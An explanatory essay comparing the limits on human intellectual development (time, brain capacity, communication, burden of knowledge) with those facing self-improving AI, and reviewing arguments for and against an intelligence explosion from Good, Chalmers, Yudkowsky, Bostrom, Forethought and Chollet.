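# Whether self-improving AI faces the limits that constrain human development

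## Self-improving agents and the limits on human development

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to make a better AI system, which in turn helps to make the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that such a process could end in an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast growth in capability driven by the process itself. For decades there were no machines to which the argument could be applied, but that changed with large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and underlie today's chatbots and coding tools. These models write programs, run experiments and generate training material, and much of this goes into later models.

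People also build on what they have already learned. A child learns to speak, a student learns physics, a few students add something to physics, and the next generation starts from there. This process is slow, partly for physical reasons. Each person has one brain and one lifetime to learn in, and can pass on knowledge only by talking, writing and showing. An AI system can run as thousands of copies, and each copy receives all of the original's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, within minutes.

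Whether a self-improving machine would develop free of the limits that hold people back depends on where those limits come from. A machine escapes any that come from the human body. But some may come from the world, such as the time an experiment takes to run, which is the same whether a person or a machine is waiting for the result. Machines may also face problems that children never have. Answering the question therefore requires knowing what a "self-improving" system does and what makes people slow to improve themselves.

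### How a system can take part in its own improvement

"Self-improvement" covers activities that have little in common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves. Nearly three quarters of the papers appeared in 2026 and have hardly any citations yet, so the survey is a better guide to what people are working on than to which results will last.

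The mildest activity is revision, in which a model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft and rewrites it, as in the Self-Refine method of 2023. The model's weights do not change, so the gain disappears when the episode ends. Revision works well when an external check can detect errors, such as a program's tests or a proof checker. Huang and colleagues found that without such a check, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Across nine models and seven language pairs, repeated revision of literary translations improved their fluency much more than their accuracy. Revision also takes a lot of computation. In a comparison of 34 ways to spend extra computation on an answer, the best gains reached 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using about twenty times as much computation.

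A system can also rewrite its scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent able to act, observe the result and try again. An agent can read and edit most of its scaffold. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement, which no practical software agent can do. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. It edits its own code, runs the changed version on a set of programming tasks, and keeps successful versions in an archive from which later attempts start.

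Changes to a scaffold last, and other agents can reuse them. The reusable part is often a "skill", a written procedure with code attached. On the SkillsBench benchmark, human-written skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 points, while model-written skills produced no measurable gain. Chen and colleagues describe half a dozen 2026 systems designed to close this gap.

Training on its own experience changes a model more deeply, because it alters the weights. In the basic method, called STaR, the model writes out its reasoning on many problems, trains on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. In a later variant, Self-Rewarding Language Models, the same model both answers and grades, so each round can improve both skills. In self-play, the model even sets its own problems. Training used to end before release, but some newer methods update the weights while the system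 is in use. One of them gives the model a periodic "sleep" in which it moves recent experience into its long-term parameters.

Finally, a system can do research for its successor by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and looking for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has discovered algorithms that were then used in the infrastructure for AI development. Anthropic's Claude models were writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, while people still decided which problems were worth working on. Unlike the other activities, research improves a different system from the one that did the work, and the new system may have a quite different design.

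Any of these activities can be bounded or open-ended, and that distinction matters more to the question of limits than which activity it is. Bounded self-refinement is improvement measured against a fixed test outside the system. An agent that keeps raising its score on the same programming tasks is doing this, however often it rewrites its code, and eventually its score can rise no further. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the tests or methods by which it improves. This process has no built-in stopping point, but also no fixed standard by which an outsider could confirm that the tenth version is better than the first. A 2026 system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine moves in this direction by changing the agent and its evaluator (whatever scores an attempt as better or worse) together, on the theory that a fixed test stops being informative once the agent has outgrown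 it.

Almost everything in the survey is bounded. Usually an automatic signal scores the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. The survey is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the leading companies, because outsiders can see only what those companies publish about their practice.

People improve against fixed tests, as a student does when cramming for an exam, but over centuries they have also changed the tests, as physicians did when they began to demand controlled trials. A fair comparison between people and machines has to include this second kind of improvement, which is slower and more collective.

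### Three limits and what follows from them

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, identifies three limits on every human mind that machines need not share: limited time to learn, fixed computing capacity, and no way to transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, mainly wanted to explain why human intelligence has the features it does, and argues that many of the most admired ones are ways of coping with these limits.

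Time limits human development. People had to become fast learners, because anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would have died before seeing them all. Learning from few examples requires what machine-learning researchers call inductive bias, which is everything that shapes a learner's conclusions apart from the data. A gazelle that runs shortly after birth has a lot of it. People need a good bias because they have to make do with roughly the data that life brings them. For a machine, the amount of data depends mostly on the budget, and buying more data has often worked better than engineering a good bias.

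The length of a life also affects when to stop exploring. Trying an unfamiliar fishing spot may mean losing a day's catch, and what one learns is useful only on later trips, so the knowledge is more valuable when more trips remain. A creature with a limited life should therefore explore when young and increasingly use what it knows as it ages, which Griffiths cites as a possible explanation of why humans have a childhood. A line of AI systems in which each passes its knowledge to the next has no obvious end, so by the same reasoning exploration should remain useful to it for much longer.

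The length of a human life also limits how much experience a person can learn from. A hundred years contain about 877,000 hours, including sleep. By Griffiths's figure, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on over 400 billion tokens of text. Tokens are often only pieces of words, so this is perhaps 300 billion words, which would take about 3,800 years to say at 150 words a minute. A person who listened at that rate day and night for a century would hear only about 8 billion words. These word counts leave out what children learn by looking at things and handling them, a kind of learning that agents in simulated worlds try to reproduce.

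The comparison also makes people look better than it should, because they do not start from nothing. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as a kind of earlier training on a larger data set, and uses a model from metalearning, the study of systems that learn how to learn. In one well-known method, a network has starting weights θ. For each task *t*, an inner loop takes one step that reduces the error Lₜ, which changes the weights to φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ), where α is the step size. An outer loop then searches for the θ that minimizes the total error after the step, Σ Lₜ(φₜ), which gives the network a good starting point for learning.

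Human development has an outer loop, evolution, and an inner loop, learning within a lifetime. A person can learn but cannot redesign their own brain, and evolution takes many generations to make a small change. An AI system that helps design its successor is working on the outer loop. This is probably the biggest difference between human development and recursive self-improvement, and comparing speeds or memory sizes does not capture it.

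Griffiths's next limit is computation. A computer scientist with a hard problem and little time can add processors, but people have only one brain, so they cut problems into parts and reuse old solutions. On this account, setting subgoals is a way of saving computation, even though it feels like a basic part of thinking. With enough computation, one could plan all the way to the final goal. For example, computers have found that any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions sit in a huge lookup table and have little pattern to them. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a booklet and passes through subgoals such as finishing one side. Similarly, Go experts found some of the moves of AI programs alien because they served no subgoal that a person could identify.

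There is a formal version of this, called rational metareasoning. A textbook rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. An agent with limited computation must first decide how much thinking to do, and picks the computation *c* that maximizes

max over actions *a* of E꜀[*u* | *a*] − cost(*c*)

where E꜀[*u* | *a*] is the expected utility of action *a* as estimated after doing computation *c*. More thinking improves the estimate but has to be worth its price. Nothing in the formula is specific to brains. A machine pays for computation too, only at a lower rate and with the option of buying more, so it is an exaggeration to say that machines escape this limit. They face it at a different scale.

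Humans and AI systems differ most sharply in how they communicate. If a tiger eats a person, what that person learned about tigers is lost, whereas if it destroyed a robot that had already sent off its data, every other robot could learn from the mistake. Griffiths treats language, teaching, writing, companies and scientific journals as ways to get around the lack of a direct connection between brains. Language comes close to copying information from one brain to another, and teaching ensures that a learner with little time gets good data. A human Go player can draw on more than one lifetime of play because earlier players wrote down and discussed what they had learned.

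Such devices can work remarkably well. Griffiths sketches how a population could carry out a calculation that none of its members could do alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after *n* observations is

p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(dₙ | h) × p(h | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁)

so each new observation only has to update the previous result. Suppose now that each person holds a single hypothesis, and that the young tend to learn from those whose hypotheses best explained the latest observation. The mix of beliefs in each generation then approximates the answer that an ideal reasoner would reach after living through the whole history. Real societies copy the prestigious and the loud as well as the accurate, so this is an idealization. It does show why a single human being is the wrong benchmark for a self-improving AI. The limits apply to individuals with full force, and human science has partly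 worked its way around them.

The limits also make each other worse. A small brain is a greater handicap when time is short, and poor communication makes it harder to draw on other people's thinking. Machines can face the same combination. Particle physics and cosmology supply little data to any learner, and a deep-space probe with scarce power and a slow link home would face limits much like a person's.

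Direct copying also has gaps. Weights fit only a network with the same architecture, so a successor with a new design has to learn from its predecessor's data and outputs, which is closer to being taught. Drawing on industrial practice, Chen and colleagues describe another problem, called "scientific amnesia", in which a training pipeline can preserve what a model has learned to do from round to round but accumulate no knowledge of how to run the next round better. People in laboratories pass on that kind of knowledge fairly routinely.

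### The brain in numbers

Griffiths gives few figures beyond the million hours. Biology supplies more, and some of them are firmer than others.

The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). For an adult who burns 2,000 kilocalories a day, that is a little under 20 watts. An analysis by Sharna Jamadar's laboratory, which combined studies of glucose use and blood flow, found that the brain uses only 5% more energy during a task than at rest. A person can spend more hours on a harder problem but can barely increase the power the brain applies to it.

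Energy is one limit on the size of the human brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* gives estimates in which the energy a cerebral cortex uses rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A macaque's cortex, with 1.7 billion neurons, uses about 26 kilocalories a day, and a human's, with 16 billion, uses about 249. A cortex with 100 billion neurons would use 1,555, roughly what an entire adult body uses at rest. The brain needs even more energy while it is growing. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues calculated in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* that the brain's consumption peaks in childhood at the equivalent of 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of its daily energy needs. The body grows slowly in the years when the brain uses the most energy, which fits the idea that human childhoods are long partly because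 of the brain's energy needs.

The other reason is wiring, which takes up a disproportionate share of the space as a brain grows. *Beyond scaling* describes a similar problem in AI. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, every token attends to every other, so the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length. The mechanisms are different, but in both cases the demands of communication inside the system grow faster than those of computation, so this limit on brain size seems less specific to biology than it first appears.

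Working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment, is tiny. In 1956 George Miller estimated its limit at about seven chunks, where a chunk is any group of items that memory treats as one, such as a familiar word. Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that the real limit is three to five. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews experiments in which people who could not rehearse silently recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or well-learned pairs. Psychologists still argue about what the limit counts. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* sets out rival accounts in terms of stores, attention and activated long-term memory, but the limit is small in all of them.

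*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behavior runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. The rate is similar in tasks that involve hardly any movement, so slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, the contestant studies the scrambled cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder took it in within 5.5 seconds, at just under 12 bits a second. A champion who memorizes a shuffled deck of cards reaches about 18 bits a second.

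Estimates for other tasks range from 5 to 50 bits a second, partly because they depend on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific* (2025), which compares human language and animal communication, estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second when measured by its sounds but only about 13 when measured by its words. The difference between 10 and 50 is small compared with sensory intake, which Zheng and Meister put near a billion bits a second.

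*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a more serious objection from Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, who argue that the figure leaves out the unconscious control of movement. In their view, this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Research consists largely of conscious tasks, so the low figure is the relevant one here, though it would mislead anyone comparing people with robots.

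Thought is also serial. Even chess grandmasters consider one line of play at a time, and a person with two competing tasks has to delay one of them. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits every second, without sleep, for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. By their generous upper estimate, the brain's synapses could hold up to about 50 terabytes, roughly ten thousand times as much. On these numbers, people run out of time to learn long before they run out of storage.

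Elon Musk has presented Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, as a way for people to communicate faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain with such an implant would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would do as well. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the underlying reason, which is that more electrodes speed up the channel but may do much less to speed up how people form the next thing worth sending. This remains a prediction, because all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Computer programs do not have this limit, and their rate of action has to be artificially reduced for them to compete with people on equal terms at the video game StarCraft.

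Some of the brain's development also depends on timing. During critical periods in early life, experience shapes the brain's wiring much more readily than it does later. In a 1970s experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganized to match. Zheng and Meister use this experiment to show how little information is involved. They calculate that narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The arithmetic may be right, but a couple of bits can matter a lot if they arrive in the only months when the brain readily takes them in. Engineers can also go back to an earlier copy of a network and train it differently, which is impossible with a cat's brain.

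### The burden of knowledge

The amount there is to learn keeps growing, which makes all of these limits matter more. The economist Benjamin Jones has measured how this growth affects the people who add to human knowledge.

Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most important work. On average, they began active research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000. The age at which they were most able to produce a great achievement rose from around 30 to nearly 40. About 40% of the rise in the average age of achievement reflects an older population, and Jones attributes the other 60% to changes in how productive people are at each age. Almost all of that change comes from productive years lost in innovators' twenties, which they did not make up at the end of their careers. Longer training seems to be the main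 cause. People whose training was cut short by the world wars had to make it up afterwards, which suggests that they could not have skipped it.

The same pattern holds for less famous inventors. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), Jones used American patents and the birth dates of some 55,000 inventors, and found that the age at first invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. The average team grew from 1.73 inventors in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the century, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. (The inventors with known birth dates are not a random sample, but the trends in team size and specialization also appear in the full data.) Jones attributes these trends to what he calls the burden of knowledge. Knowledge accumulates, but each person is born without any and absorbs it at a limited rate, so every generation has more to learn before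 it can contribute. People respond by studying longer or by learning a narrower field, and narrow specialists need colleagues. For example, the microprocessor began as Ted Hoff's idea, but neither he nor his collaborator Stan Mazor knew how to turn it into a working chip, so a third engineer, Federico Faggin, did that.

A person can spend thirty years reaching the frontier of knowledge, and this looks like the clearest case of a limit that machines escape. A language model learns from a large part of the written record in a single training run, and every copy starts with what the original learned.

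In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge slows economic growth in much the same way as a second mechanism, which economists call fishing out. People find the easy ideas first, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Jones's evidence on age, teams and specialization supports the burden as part of the explanation, but it does not rule out fishing out, and Jones allows that both may operate. Machines have a large advantage if research has become harder because people must study longer, but if the ideas themselves are getting harder to find, machines will face the same difficulty, and sooner because they work faster.

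### People and machines side by side

An entry in the table counts as disputed if informed people disagree about whether the machine's advantage is real or would last. Few of them think the human figures could be off by enough to matter.

| Limit | People | AI systems | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Under a million hours in a life | Hundreds of billions of words in one training run, already in 2020; many copies can gather experience at once | Yes: whether good data will run out, and whether simulated practice can stand in for the real world |
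| Computing capacity | One brain on about 20 watts, with almost no reserve for hard problems | Engineers can add chips and spend more on harder problems | Yes: chips, electricity and the cost of moving data may become the limit |
| Communication | Speech, at about 13 bits a second counted by words | Exact copying between systems of the same build | Copying itself, no. Whether systems also pass on knowledge of how to improve, yes |
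| Working memory | Three to five chunks | Whole documents at once, at a cost that rises steeply with length in standard transformers | Partly: holding a long text is easier than using all of it well |
| Speed of deliberate thought | About 10 bits a second, one line of thought at a time | Much faster, with many lines in parallel | The speed, no. Whether it speeds up research that has to wait for experiments, yes |
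| Early plasticity | Critical periods that nobody can rerun | Engineers can retrain a network or return to an earlier copy | Partly: new training can overwrite old skills |
| Burden of knowledge | Leading innovators started research at about 31 in 2000, against 23 in 1900 | Each copy starts with everything the original learned | Yes: the ideas themselves may be getting harder to find |
| Redesign of the learner | Evolution, over many generations | Engineers, with growing help from AI systems | Yes: whether each redesign makes the next one easier or harder |

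## The view that the limits are biological and machines escape them

A person who wants to think better has to do it with the brain they were born with. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion see this as the main reason human progress has been slow, and they expect machines that can redesign their successors to get much further. The view began as a short argument about design, and its defenders have since tried to support it with evidence from human evolution and the differences between brains and computers.

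### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The definition and the argument together take up three sentences. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
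3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine can design one that is better still, and the gains do not dwindle away. *(assumed)*
5. So machine intelligence will rise far above human intelligence.

Step 3 holds because people designed the first machine, so a better designer than people can improve on it. Step 4 assumes that each gain permits a further one. Good never states this assumption, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the repetition as only implicit in the original passage. The first machine is by definition better than people at everything, including design. The definition does not cover the second machine, which might be better than the first at physics but no better at designing machines. Or the next improvement might be too hard to find, even for a cleverer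 machine.

Even an endless series of improvements can produce only a small total gain. If the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the last, the machines never get more than about 21% above their starting level. If every improvement is 10%, they pass 100 times their starting level after 49 rounds.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, according to passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, though his guess that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry fits today's language models well. The missed date does not weaken his argument, which is about what happens once the machine exists.

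### Chalmers's proportionality premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's few lines into a formal argument that states step 4 openly. Chalmers argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. They will probably do so by a method that they can go on improving, such as machine learning. (People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but that method is hard to improve.)

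The last step, to superintelligence, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If one system is more intelligent than another, it is also better at designing intelligent systems, by at least the same proportion. In symbols, let G(*x*) be the capability of a system *x*, and G′(*x*) the capability of the best system that *x* could create. The thesis is that whenever *a* is more capable than *b*,

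G′(*a*) / G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*)

If people can create a system δ times as capable as themselves, where δ is greater than 1, the thesis implies that this system can create one at least δ times as capable as itself, and so on. Capability can therefore compound, reaching at least δⁿ times the human level after *n* rounds.

The capability could be programming ability, as long as other abilities that people care about rise with it. It does not have to be intelligence, which may not be a single measurable thing. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, over enough rounds of self-improvement to get far beyond people.

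Chalmers says that perhaps the most promising objection to the whole argument is that this thesis is false. People might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, or might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers finds both unlikely and takes diminishing returns more seriously. His reply to diminishing returns is that small differences in ability can have huge effects. For example, Alan Turing was not so different from an average person, yet he designed a computer and the average person does not. This reply is weak because the thesis is about how well a mind can produce better minds, and neither Turing's computer nor anything else in human history is an example of that.

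The philosopher David Thorstad also finds the case for the thesis weak. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's critique cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But Chalmers's premise is about better designers, so these findings count heavily against it only if such designers would have little to offer except more hardware.

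Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. His examples include wars and other disasters, shortages of energy or money, a lack of desire to build such systems, and deliberate prevention. He considers the last two the most likely. The conclusion is therefore weaker than it sounds, because someone who expects an electricity shortage to stop the process can accept every premise and still expect no intelligence explosion.

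### The argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) looks to human ancestry for better evidence of what return a mind gets when it uses its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares this process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. In the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was only 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes.

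Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same overall anatomy. Natural selection, which has no foresight, turned an ape's brain into one that could do science in a few hundred thousand generations. So modest changes to a primate brain brought an enormous gain in ability. Later gains also don't seem to have been much harder to get. Yudkowsky estimates that it took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had diminished steeply, the later step should have taken far longer.

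The brain's energy use is further evidence. Our ancestors' brains grew even though they already used a lot of energy, so extra thinking must have remained useful enough to justify the extra food. If it had stopped helping much, a mutation that made the brain more efficient would have led to a smaller brain that did the same work on less food.

The mathematics of natural selection also implies that the benefit of each mutation cannot have become tiny. A new mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and needs about 1,800 generations. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. If each improvement to the brain had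 brought much less benefit than the one before, human evolution would have nearly stopped.

A self-improving AI works on its own mind, so a gain in ability can speed up the next gain. Natural selection shaped human minds from outside, and farming, science and computers made people far more productive without improving their brains. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving system either to stop improving early or to improve very rapidly.

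The main objection is that much of the human advantage may come from a one-time gain. People far outnumber chimpanzees and can talk and write, so landing on the Moon was the work of a whole civilization, not one large brain. If learning to accumulate knowledge is a threshold a species crosses only once, a machine somewhat cleverer than people would not get a similar jump. Yudkowsky replies that such a young species is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already, and that the next could be the ability to copy whole skills from one mind to another. He also admits that growth records alone can hardly settle the matter.

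The evolutionary evidence counters the pessimistic view that every step up in intelligence requires many times more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough to get from an ape's brain to a human one. It is much weaker evidence of how hard the next step will be for engineers because, as Yudkowsky accepts, what is hard for them almost certainly differs from what was hard for evolution. A gain in intelligence may also bring less power than one might expect. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the book on this point.

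### Bostrom's list of digital advantages

Bostrom's 2014 book lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over brains. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list.

Several of the advantages are in the hardware. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about 2 billion cycles, ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibers at no more than 120 meters a second, and between processors at up to the speed of light. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic meters. An electronic system with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet. The human brain, at under one and a half liters, is far smaller than its signal speed requires, so its energy needs probably limit its size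 more than slow signals do.

The advantages in software may matter more. Engineers can change one part of a program, see what happens and undo the change, which is very hard to do with a living brain. They can also copy a program as often as their hardware allows, and copies that store their memories in the same format could merge them every hour, so each would know what the others had learned. A group of copies with the same goal would also avoid the conflicts over aims that slow human organizations. People find seeing easy because the brain has special machinery for it, but they have to use general-purpose thinking for engineering and programming. A digital mind could have special machinery for those tasks too.

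A 1999 chess game illustrates what people lose by being unable to copy skills. Garry Kasparov played over the Internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 usually voting on each move, and won after four months. The team played far better than its best individual members, but it could not give those members' skill to everyone else. Yudkowsky uses the game as evidence that people combine their thinking poorly, but he later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the evidence.

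The speed figures are easy to misread because they compare components rather than whole minds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) assumes that each copy of a leading language model produces about ten words a second. That is 600 words a minute, or four times the speed of ordinary speech. A model needs a huge number of operations for each word, which removes nearly all of the ten-million-fold advantage. However, If Anyone Builds It's *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that superintelligent machines will think at least 10,000 times as fast as people.

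### A million years of research in one year

Copying and speed are most powerful together. Suppose that a company trains one system that can do the work of a good AI researcher, and then runs 100,000 copies of it at ten times human speed. In one year they do

100,000 copies × 10 years of work each = 1,000,000 researcher-years

The number of copies is plausible. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that this number would grow to many millions within a few years.

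Nothing in this example is cleverer than a person, so the case now depends on how easily a trained system can be copied rather than on Good's ultraintelligent machine. If human researchers start work at 31, as Jones's leading innovators did in 2000, then 100,000 of them have spent a total of about 3 million years growing up and studying, while the company trains its system once and copies it.

But a million researcher-years still gives each copy only ten years of thinking, and much research has to happen in sequence because it builds on earlier results. Yudkowsky points out that Intel did not double its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and that science in general seems to gain much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He mostly blames human institutions for this, in which case copies of an AI could do better. If the reason is instead that discoveries depend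 on earlier ones, the copies will have the same problem. They also start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so many of them may have the same idea.

The example also assumes that an hour of the system's thinking is worth an hour of a researcher's. Forethought considers that early systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. At a thousand to one, the million researcher-years would be equivalent to only a thousand. Forethought expects this gap to shrink as the software becomes more efficient, which seems reasonable, but the first years could still be much less dramatic than the original calculation would lead us to expect. The copies also have to wait for experiments, and a three-month training run is equivalent to two and a half years of human thinking time for a researcher who thinks ten times as fast as a person.

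### From fewer limits to no limits

None of this shows that a machine without the brain's limits would have no limits. There may be others that we don't notice because people think slowly. In Yudkowsky's example, astronomers who could think twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. In theoretical mathematics, by contrast, the speed of thought is almost the only limit.

Yudkowsky thinks most fields are closer to mathematics, since most laboratories would not close at night if their equipment were the bottleneck. This shows there is some room for faster researchers, but perhaps not much. A laboratory open eight hours a day can triple its output before its equipment is in use around the clock. After that, more thinking helps only if it leads to better experiments or equipment.

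Careful defenders of the view do not claim that machines have no limits. Chalmers accepts that physics limits both speed and intelligence. He argues only that people are probably nowhere near those limits, because it would be surprising if evolution had just reached them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite growth, even though some of the field's models contain it. The claim worth testing is that the next limit lies far above human ability.

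Recent defenders have narrowed the claim further. In the Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from AI that can do all the work of AI research, which is a lower bar than surpassing everyone at everything. They ask whether better software alone could produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no increase in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips. Their answer depends on whether each doubling of research effort at least doubles what the software can do. They accept that experiments and long training runs could slow the process, and that it would end as the software approached the best that the hardware allows. A later paper, *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, models how far away that point is. Good had written that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, whereas Eth and Davidson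 consider theirs "at least decently likely" and add that "we can't be confident either way".

Much of the recent modeling also measures how efficiently AI runs, and therefore how many artificial researchers a given set of computers can support, rather than how intelligent AI is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. It treats this as a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But it finds that nobody has yet properly modeled the intelligence explosion that Good described.

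## The view that intelligence depends on its surroundings, in machines as in people

Some AI researchers, economists and anthropologists think that most of what a clever person can do comes from a body, an upbringing, tools and other people's knowledge, so a much better brain in the same surroundings would achieve only a little more. They therefore reject the case for an intelligence explosion, which assumes that intelligence is inside a machine and that better design can keep raising it. In their view, a machine free of the brain's limits would soon run into other limits that were already there.

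### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, gave the best-known statement of this view in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay first published with "impossibility" in its title. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

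Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. A mind can therefore be good only at particular problems, as an octopus is good at being an octopus. The theorem is true, but "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns in them at all. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of

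(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

which is one half before any flips and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always predicts 73% does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias and badly on most others, while the rule learns the bias of any coin within a few hundred flips. A person is more general still, and would notice a coin that alternated between heads and tails, which the rule cannot do. Since the real world is full of patterns, one mind can be better than another at nearly everything that matters.

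Chollet also argues that a brain needs the right body and upbringing. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company never learn to speak (Chollet admits that the evidence here is scarce). He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output. Yudkowsky replies that evolution had no reason to store in the genes what every childhood supplied, so feral children tell us little about what a designed mind would need. A mind could also need some experience without needing a lot. In 2017, the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human, without learning from human games. But Go is an unusually favorable example, because its rules are the whole environment and a computer can reproduce them perfectly.

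Chollet also argues that if people's brains determined what they achieve, those with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power, and they don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language of perhaps 5,000 words and never seen writing. Yudkowsky points out that Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. Human brains are so alike that the differences between them reveal little about what a very different mind could do. By Chollet's reasoning, an observer who had met only chimpanzees could have concluded that no ape would ever build a rocket. I think Yudkowsky has the better argument, but the prehistoric example is still a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence alone is enough to achieve great things.

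The essay's central claim is that civilization as a whole creates AI. No single person could build an AI system. Billions of people did it over thousands of years, with the help of books, mathematics and computers. An AI system would be one more contributor, no more able than a person to build something more intelligent than itself. Chollet writes that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up only 50 times, which would still be enormous.

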